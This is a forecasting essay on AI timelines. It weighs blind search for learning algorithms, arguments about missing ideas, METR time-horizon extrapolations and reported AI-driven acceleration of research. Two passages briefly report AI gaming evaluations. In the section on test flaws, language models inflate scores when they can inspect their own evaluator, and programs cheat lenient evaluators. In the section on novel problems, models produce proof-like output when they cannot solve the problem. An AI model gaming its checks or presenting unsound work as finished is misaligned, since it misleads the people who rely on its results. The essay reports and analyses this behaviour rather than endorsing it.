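If an H100 chip does at most 10^15 FLOP per second, a five-minute run on one chip uses no more than 3×10^17 FLOP. The largest training run assumed earlier for 2025 is more than a billion times bigger. Any search that tries many candidates has to test them in runs far smaller than the largest training runs, as the table shows.

| Candidate | Time to score it | Number tried |
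|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero program | 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds on one processor core | About 10^13 |
| Five-minute language-model training | 5 minutes on an H100 | About 255 before Karpathy's loop stalled |
| Evolved reinforcement-learning rule | At most 5 hours on an A100 | At least 240 in a run |
| Lifetime-sized trial | 32 years on a chip doing 10^15 FLOP per second | 1 million for 10^30 FLOP |

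Even somewhat more realistic tests take far more computing time. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 45 hours on a B200, a newer chip than the H100. In that time, a search could run 540 five-minute tests. A model that size is still small, and a million such training runs would take 45 million chip-hours. The researchers therefore had another language model predict how experiments would turn out, but they warn that accurate predictions of past experiments do not guarantee reliable predictions as the search continues.

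A search that tests candidates only on small problems can discard components that help on larger ones. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* compared the full DiscoRL rule with a version that lacked its auxiliary components, on grid worlds that changed partway through training. Over a whole run, the version without them did slightly better on an 8×8 grid but much worse on a 16×16 grid.

Short tests can mislead in the same way. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm until it reaches a certain height. After 500,000 steps, agents using Gaspard's new rule almost always failed. Their average score was −499, about the same as agents using the untrained rule scored even after 4 million steps. But by 4 million steps, four of the five agents using the new rule had learned to reach the goal. An outer search that stopped every trial at 500,000 steps would have found no difference between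 a rule that learns slowly and one that learns nothing.

Small tests sometimes predict larger results. AutoML-Zero's best program kept its lead on inputs at least ten times the size of those it evolved on, and DiscoRL reportedly worked for larger agents. In an example Pope cites, OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. But OpenAI was predicting how one known method would improve with size. An outer search involves the harder task of predicting which of many unfamiliar methods will be best at a size where testing them would take too much compute.

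A search can also exploit a flaw in the test. If it keeps reusing the same test cases, candidates can come to fit those cases without getting better at the task. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, found that scores rose misleadingly when language models could influence or inspect their own evaluation, so they kept the evaluator private. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to correct several evaluators from earlier work that gave high scores to programs that cheated. Both problems can arise without a clever language model, because a blind search keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake in the scoring.

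Brain-level learning may be especially hard to score with little compute, because a five-minute test mostly rewards learning fast at the start, so a human infant would do very badly.

### How much the gains owe to guidance

The recent searches needed only hundreds of edits to improve a language-model training program, whereas AutoML-Zero tried trillions of programs to improve on a two-layer network. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the difference in search size probably comes from the prior knowledge of the language model proposing the edits and from starting with a working program.

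The search for reinforcement-learning rules offers a more controlled comparison. The researchers ran the same search twice with each of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. On a scale where 1 marks the top of the reference range, the best rules scored between 0.65 and 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and between 0.37 and 0.47 with Claude. The scoring and the number of candidates were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the rules the models generated. Four runs are a small sample, but the two ranges are far from overlapping.

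The evolutionary part of these systems may contribute little. Gupta and colleagues, cited by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, compared 30 fixed search strategies, all with the same budget. None reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems, and a full imitation of AlphaEvolve's method came last. This resembles the earlier finding about architectures, that the choice of search method matters less when human knowledge has already made good candidates common. Here, that knowledge comes through a language model.

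Researchers now disagree about how much of the search the model should control. Farahbakhsh and colleagues let it decide which earlier attempts to study and which directions to drop, and report better results at lower cost. Ai and colleagues found that giving the model this control lowered scores and raised costs, so they had it write the candidates while a separate system directed the search. In both designs, what the search tries depends on the model's knowledge, so faster progress with better models is little evidence of how well random edits would do.

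DiscoRL is harder to dismiss because its meta-network started out random, the researchers didn't specify what its predictions should mean, and the learning rule improved as they added more varied games. A proponent of blind search can reasonably cite this as a sign that the approach improves with scale. But DiscoRL searched for only one part of a training algorithm and relied on people for the rest, including networks already known to learn well. It is good evidence that gradient-based search can find a useful learning rule within a human design, but much weaker evidence that a search could find the whole design.

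A more direct test would be to rerun a search like AutoML-Zero with thousands of times more computation and a language that allows loops, and see whether it gets from two-layer networks to anything like modern methods. If it did, and the computation needed rose slowly with each improvement, the case for blind search would be considerably stronger.

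## Search guided by researchers or by AI systems

Blind search would need too many trials, so a forecaster might instead assume that researchers or AI systems choose what to try. This would take far fewer trials, but the forecaster would then have to show that the researchers or AI systems will have the right ideas by 2036. Evolution's success is no evidence for that, because evolution produced intelligence without using ideas about it.

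### Why Byrnes expects people to design the learner

Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm by hand and to use automated search only for tuning. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* gives engineers the role that evolution played and their code the role of the genome.

Part of Byrnes's case comes from the history of engineering. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they did not use an evolutionary search to design their aircraft. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms directly, and when Byrnes wrote, he knew of no automated search that had produced a state-of-the-art one. DiscoRL has since weakened that claim, though it worked within a framework designed by people. One commenter objected that machine learning differs from aircraft design because training is already a huge automated search, and trained models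 had improved massively with little change in the training algorithms. Byrnes conceded that such comparisons have limits, but added that the training algorithms had changed too, most notably with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

Byrnes's argument about time is stronger. He assumes that each trial of a brain-like learner would take at least weeks, and perhaps more than a year. Programmers would not wait decades while an outer search made one slow edit after another. They would look at each result, guess what went wrong and test the guess on something small. Byrnes thinks such a slow search would supply only dozens of bits of design, enough to tune an algorithm but not to invent one. By the earlier limit, 26 generations of 40,000 candidates could supply at most 400 bits, so even a very large budget doesn't change his conclusion much.

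The search could instead look for a system that starts out with knowledge and can keep extending it. Byrnes argues that this is hard to select for, because a candidate asked to read a biology textbook and answer questions can pass either by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology. The more it knows at the start, the less the score rewards learning. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Textbooks about invented subjects might help, but someone would need a way to produce a great many of them.

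Byrnes also expects an algorithm that nobody understands to run slowly. A network built to multiply matrices might have to imitate a computer's memory by multiplying matrices, even though the chip has real memory. He estimates the slowdown at orders of magnitude. The commenter who had objected to the comparison with aircraft expected much less than a factor of ten, because designers can choose a network that suits the chip. Neither had measured the slowdown, and a factor of ten would be small compared with the other uncertainties in how much computation the search would need.

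Another commenter listed searches that the essay had neglected, including AutoML-Zero and a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues. The 2021 search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn to predict future reward. Byrnes replied that it had chosen one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, for use with what would probably be thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that their search language could express existing algorithms. Byrnes's reply is weaker against AutoML-Zero, which began with empty programs, but the best that search found was a slightly better two-layer network.

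The commenter who expected only a small speed penalty also thought the weak progress of such searches justified raising the estimated computation for a fully automated approach, perhaps from 10^28 to 10^33 operations, but not ruling the approach out. At the 2036 prices extrapolated earlier, that would raise the cost from about $100 million to $10 trillion.

Byrnes thinks an outer search could help design a brain-like system. He guesses that specifying how the system's regions connect would take hundreds of bits, or a few thousand, and that automated search could supply some of them. Under the earlier limit, a search of 1,000 generations could gain up to 10,000 bits, so this job might be feasible. It is a much more plausible job for a large search than inventing the whole learner, but someone has to invent the learner's core first.

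### The bitter lesson and Clune's programme

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. This seems to favour automated search. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Building in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off.

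Byrnes answers that every success on Sutton's list came from an algorithm that people wrote. That seems a fair reading, because people still wrote the search and learning procedures that replaced hand-coded knowledge of chess positions or vocal tracts. Sutton's history is good evidence against programming the contents of a mind by hand, but much weaker evidence about who should write the learning algorithm.

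Clune expects learned architectures and learning rules to replace hand-designed ones, as learned features did in computer vision. Researchers in that field first wrote whole systems by hand. Later they designed detectors for features such as edges and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 they let the algorithm learn the features too. In 2019, Clune noted that automated searches had produced the best architectures on two standard image collections.

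Clune also doubted that people could assemble an intelligent machine by hand. His incomplete list of possible parts runs to dozens, and a version of one part that works well with some of the others may fail with the rest. Thirty parts with three versions each would give about 200 trillion combinations. He thought the automated path would probably succeed first, but he was very unsure. The number of combinations is also a problem for an automated search, and researchers can at least rule out most of them without testing them. Since he wrote, the biggest advances have come from language models built on the transformer, which people designed.

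### A simple core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that people have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks language models lack it and will never reach human level in the sense he cares about, which includes founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The design has to fit in the genome and had little time to change after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet people with this same design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

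Byrnes is right that an algorithm can be simple to write down but hard to discover. This makes forecasting difficult, because even a simple, powerful algorithm could go undiscovered for decades. He admits that very profitable technologies seldom go undiscovered for years, but it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases, and a short mathematical proof can also take a very long time to find. By his own account, researchers have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and none has led to a simulation with practical uses.

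He thinks superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research once somebody has the core working well enough to impress people. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore about when the discovery will happen. He guesses 5 to 25 years, but adds that nobody really knows. Counted from mid-2025, that range runs from mid-2030 to mid-2050. If the probability were spread evenly across it, slightly under a third would fall before the end of 2036.

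### How many ideas are missing?

Benson-Tilsen thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that people have few of them. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) records his debate on this with the researcher Abram Demski. Demski saw a 50% to 60% chance that AI would be rapidly improving itself by about 2030, while Benson-Tilsen saw a less than 4% chance that the leading companies' current line of work would produce such AI by then.

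He distinguishes forming an idea from copying one. A child largely works out for itself what a chair is and then attaches the word, whereas a language model gets the concept mostly from human text. That text also leaves out most of the thinking behind it. Mathematicians publish proofs without the false starts and discarded hunches, so a model trained on their papers has no record of how they made their discoveries.

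Demski agreed that language models needed far more data than people and did badly on unfamiliar questions. For example, he had noticed that their proofs of new theorems tended to hide basic errors. This example has dated quickly, since by late 2026 Rodriguez reported in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI had helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Helping to settle a problem may not require the kind of new concepts Benson-Tilsen has in mind, but it is hard to argue that these systems only repeat textbook material.

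A participant in the debate compared AI research to whack-a-mole, because each time researchers fix one shortcoming, another appears. The participant suggested that researchers may need a general theory of intelligence before they can expect to finish. Demski replied that this is a good argument about AI safety, where the first failure may be fatal, but a poor one about AI capabilities, where researchers can fail and try again as often as they like.

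Unlimited retries make eventual success more likely, but they don't determine when it will happen. They work best when researchers can see each failure, because they can then train the system until it passes the test. If human-level AI needs three new ideas at once, and two of them don't change any score on their own, researchers face the same lack of feedback that defeats a blind search and must rely on theory or luck.

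Demski's other answer was that AI systems need not have the ideas themselves. If they take over the routine parts of research, people will have more time to think creatively. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would help, but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He argued that most people never have a fundamental idea, so ten times as much spare time will not produce ten times as many fundamental ideas.

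### Does a new paradigm mean a long wait?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if language models never reach human level, human-level AI would not necessarily be far off. He lists as landmarks neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

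Alexander estimates the wait for the next landmark advance using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine years, and one as important as deep learning in about 16. He gives a 25% chance that an advance the size of the transformer will come within three years, and the same chance that one the size of deep learning will come within five.

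He doesn't show how he gets from nine years to three, but a standard version of the rule gives the same numbers. Suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between two landmarks. If t years have passed since the last one, then:

chance that the next one comes within x years = x/(t + x)

Setting t to 9 and x to 3 gives 3/12, or 25%. For an advance like the transformer, the formula gives a 53% chance in the ten years to the end of 2036 and a 25% chance of a wait of more than 27 years. For one like deep learning, it gives a 38% chance in the same ten years and a 25% chance of a wait of more than 48 years.

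In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule applied to Alexander's own list would have predicted the next landmark in about 1985, but deep learning didn't arrive until 2010. The rule allows a 21% chance of a delay that long, so this doesn't refute it, but a rule that fits both 1985 and 2010 is little help in forecasting a particular decade.

A bigger problem is that the rule estimates the wait for the next advance of a given size, and that advance might not be the one that leads to human-level AI. If Benson-Tilsen is right, human-level AI will require several more advances. The table assumes that big advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, and it uses Alexander's figures of 9 and 16 years as the median waits.

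| Advances still needed | Chance by end of 2036, if each is like the transformer | If each is like deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 54% | 35% |
| Two | 18% | 7% |
| Three | 4% | 1% |

Alexander would call these estimates too low. The easy discoveries may be gone, but the number of researchers has grown at a record pace, and he expects AI systems to join them. He also thinks a new paradigm could spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer mostly because companies had to scale up, which they have now done. The speed matters because a new paradigm that still took five years to develop would have to arrive by the end of 2031, and under his rule a transformer-sized advance has only a 36% chance of arriving by then.

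He also argues that companies won't risk trying new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stops, he expects the companies to spend a few months trying existing proposals and then resume progress. That could happen, but only if one of those proposals works. By Byrnes's account, decades of work on the cortex have not produced a usable algorithm, which suggests that there may be no suitable proposal to try.

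Readers of the Astral Codex Ten essay mostly argued about continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Some thought language models lack it for reasons more training cannot fix. Others blamed economics, since a company that replaces its model every few months has little reason to let the old one keep learning. One reader pointed out that speed matters too. An assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new employee learns in five or ten. Such a system might do a lot of office work and still be far from brain-level learning.

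### How much AI research AI systems already do

Byrnes expects language models to help find the new paradigm only in the way search engines and programming tools do. Whether that is still a fair description depends on what is happening inside a few companies, which are also the source of most of the evidence.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people decide what to work on. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

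Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although more code does not necessarily mean more progress. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers a later measure, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and "leads" includes work that people supervise.

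The best outside evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main measure was Anthropic's index of test scores, which included three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was also about a twofold speedup, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

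METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to the use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check that figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found persuasive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap.

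Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports two warnings from METR about the index. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison. The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

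In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported a far larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This could be consistent with a doubling of the pace of progress. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of the work that limits progress, and no faster at the rest, all of the work would take 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The gap could also exist because enthusiastic users overestimated the effect, and the published evidence isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

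Anthropic's official position has changed over the same months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI help doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company said its models had not reached this threshold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The earlier finding of no sustained doubling is therefore out of date, but the new finding rests partly on a forecast.

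A doubling does not show whether the process will sustain itself. Suppose that each generation of AI cuts the time needed for a given piece of research by 30%, while the research needed for the next generation grows by 20%. Each generation then takes 16% less time than the last, falling from 12 months to about 10 and then 8.5. If the research needed grows by 50% instead, each generation takes 5% longer, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks and thought that AI's contribution was growing, which favours continued acceleration. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a single year is a short period from which to estimate either rate.

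### What faster research would have to achieve

Researchers at Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes think those contributions are the ones that are missing. In 2025, Demski argued that automating routine work would speed up research. Benson-Tilsen replied that working three times faster on the wrong ideas would not help, and doubted that the leading companies were working on the right ones.

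If AI doubled the rate of fundamental discoveries from now on, the chance of two more transformer-sized advances by the end of 2036 would rise from 18% to 46% under the assumptions of the earlier table. If it sped up only the engineering, the chance would stay near 18%. But if language models can reach human level without a new paradigm, the table doesn't apply, and faster engineering may be enough.

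The example of evolution does not help us choose between these cases. A forecaster who relies on AI systems to do the searching needs to know when they will be able to pick promising questions and recognise good answers. The only direct evidence on that is how their abilities have been changing.

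## Extrapolating from what AI systems can do now

Forecasters who extrapolate from current AI systems rely on three premises:

1. Measured capability has risen steadily for years.
2. The causes of the rise will last until AI reaches human level.
3. The measurements track the abilities that human-level AI requires.

The evidence for steady growth is good. Most disagreement is about how long the causes of that growth will last and whether the tests measure the right abilities.

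### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires people with about five years' experience on average in software, machine learning or security, and times them on more than a hundred tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

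chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the task length at which the chance of success is one half (the 50% time horizon), and k determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, k is 1, and halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. The success rate would then reach 99% on tasks of about ten minutes. That figure is inferred from the curve, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more short tasks to measure.

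A model's success rate can vary widely across tasks at its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original series. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with three times a year before 2024.

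This pace holds up well when people redo the analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, which would shift a forecast by about five months at four months per doubling. It would be worse if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, because that could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

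But doublings are not all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is mildly reassuring for a forecast that starts at 16 hours, because that is above the range where difficulty barely rose, but nobody has measured difficulty anywhere near 2,000 hours.

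Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI has a scale on which every step is an equal improvement, the way every degree on a thermometer is an equal rise in temperature. If so, whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure. A forecaster can accept this and still predict when the horizon will reach a given length, but needs a separate reason to call that length human-level.

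### What Epoch's index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

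Naam reports a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent pace. The index is especially useful now because METR considers its own time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

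The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend heavily on tests that a computer can mark and so could miss the same abilities.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a forecaster decides that AI will have reached human level when it can complete a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the number of doublings needed is:

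log2(2,000/16) ≈ 7

At four months each, they take 28 months and end in autumn 2028. At seven months each, they take 49 months and end in mid-2030. The next table adds other assumptions.

| Success rate | Time per doubling | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months, then 10% less each time | Early 2028 |
| 50% | 4 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 50% | 4 months until the end of 2027, then 7 | Spring 2029 |
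| 50% | 7 months | Mid-2030 |
| 80% | 4 months | Spring 2029 |
| 80% | 7 months | Summer 2031 |

All these dates fall well within the decade, but the starting point is uncertain. Sixteen hours is a lower bound at the edge of METR's test set, so the true horizon in May could have been longer, which would make the dates earlier. But a worker who fails at half of all year-long projects is not reliable, and even an 80% success rate would be poor for many jobs.

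The row with a slowdown follows *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, which predicts the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies at first used little of their computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computation. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) makes this point more strongly, citing the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. If he is right, future progress will have to come mostly from other sources. Better methods are one possibility, since METR found that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration.

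The row with shrinking doubling times is based on the assumption that AI keeps speeding up AI research. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She has also called for much better evidence, and much more of it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, the acceleration could end when spending levels off.

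### What justifies the induction?

Demski made a simpler extrapolation in his debate with Benson-Tilsen. He compared the writing of successive models to levels of schooling:

| Model | Released | Level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Elementary school |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Middle school |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | High school |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undergraduate |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Graduate school |

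The last two had reached their level in every subject at once. If progress continued at a similar pace, AI would soon surpass the best people in every field. Demski thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level.

The comparison shows how much the models improved, but it's a poor basis for predicting when AI will reach human level. The steps took 8, 16, 33 and 12 months, and the scale has no level after graduate school. Demski also acknowledged that GPT-4 made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic while scoring very well on the SAT's math section.

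Benson-Tilsen thought that arguments like this one leave out a premise. AI systems have learned many new tasks, and people infer that they will soon succeed at truly novel ones. He asked what justifies that inference and suggested some possible answers. Perhaps the tasks have been getting steadily more novel and will continue to. Perhaps AI doesn't need to be creative, because it can help human researchers build a creative successor. Or perhaps it is already fully creative.

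AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, but if it is not creative, human researchers will have to supply any missing ideas. The claim that AI's tasks are getting more novel requires evidence about the specific abilities sceptics think it lacks.

### A ceiling set by human data

Benson-Tilsen replied to Demski that language models learn from text that people wrote, so their progress could easily stop somewhere within the human range. Demski agreed that this defeated his odd-coincidence argument as he had stated it.

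Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, has long argued that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

Demski replied that developers have already changed training in ways that raise the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write in large quantities. Training on human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022, rewards answers that people prefer, so the limit becomes people's ability to recognise a better answer. Since 2024, developers have also used problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem with a long chain of reasoning, and the developers train it on the attempts that worked. No human needs to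 be able to solve the problem or judge the reasoning.

He also thought that a model could go beyond its data by combining what it knows. In one experiment, a model trained only on examples of an unnamed function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write out the function's code, which was not in the training data.

The results of 2026 support Demski on tasks whose answers can be checked. The 87-year-old mathematical problem that AI helped settle shows that these systems can produce results people had not already written down. The results are much less encouraging on other tasks. METR's November update added tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at those than at coding. For example, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A simple form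 of the objection predicted that human data would limit AI performance on everything. That prediction was wrong, but training on checkable answers has not yet improved judgment as much as coding.

### Poor performance on novel problems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do badly when a problem differs too much from their training examples. Demski described an example from his own use of language models. He could discuss category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, with them at length and find no flaw in their explanations, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply the ideas in a slightly new way.

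Demski suspected that training was partly to blame. Developers reward models for doing what the user asks, so a model asked for a proof produces something that looks like one even when it can't solve the problem. If he is right, better training could fix this without a new kind of system. But he allowed that the models might be good at problems close to their training examples and bad at the rest.

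In November 2025, Bouchard stated a testable version of the objection. Language models had produced trillions of words, but Bouchard knew of none that had come up with a correct and novel idea in any academic or technical field. That claim is now very hard to defend. AI has helped settle an old problem in mathematics, and AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write new programs, had already improved the best known results on several others. A critic could credit the people and search procedures around the models, but then the claim would no longer be about what systems built on language models can do.

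A narrower version of the objection still holds. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. Designing a good test requires working out what would be worth knowing, whereas in a famous open problem the question has already been chosen. Marcus's broader position also stands. In September, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence.

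### Slow learning from few examples

Bouchard's main objection is that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data. AlphaStar learned StarCraft II by imitating many human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a professional player practices 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which adds up to about 23 years of play. On these figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Developers often make up for slow learning with more data, but for many skills the data do not exist. For example, therapists rarely record their sessions, and business negotiations are usually private.

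AlphaStar dates from 2019, and its 60,000 years of play are weak evidence of how a current language model would learn a new game. A professional player also starts with general skills learned outside the game, whereas AlphaStar trained only on StarCraft. Even so, Demski accepted that his forecast should be later if models kept needing so much more data than people.

He gave two reasons to expect improvement. First, in the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person meets while growing up, and some models reached the level of GPT-2 through changes to the architecture and more passes through the same data. Second, larger models tend to learn more from each example, so today's models, which Demski compared to a parrot trained on the whole internet, might be inefficient partly because they are small compared with a human brain.

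The BabyLM results are less impressive on Demski's scale, which rates GPT-2's writing at the level of a middle-school student. They show that a better training algorithm can greatly reduce the data needed, but not that it can train a model to expert level on as much data as a human gets.

Newer evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI score was 0.5% at launch in March 2026. In September, the language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard software. Still, learning the rules of a small game is much easier than learning a trade, and developers can train their models on similar games.

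### No learning after training ends

After AlphaStar reached the top league, its win rate levelled off. Some leading players thought this was because each region's league had only about 200 people, so they met AlphaStar repeatedly and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar's weights were fixed, so it could not learn from them. Bouchard thinks most work resembles this, because the situation keeps changing and workers have to adapt. Research is an extreme case, and Bouchard concludes that a system that cannot adapt in this way could not do research as people do.

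This prediction still stands, though AI now does more research than the prediction might suggest. People at Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant, but The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If models lack continual learning for economic reasons, as some readers of Astral Codex Ten thought, companies could add it when it becomes profitable. Nothing published in 2026 shows a model building up expertise over months of work as an employee does.

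METR did not design its tasks to detect this weakness. Each task comes with everything a newcomer needs, so the human completion times are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. METR warns that an AI system with an eight-hour horizon could not do a professional's usual eight hours of work. The professional has learned things on the job that METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks.

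### Tests that do not represent work

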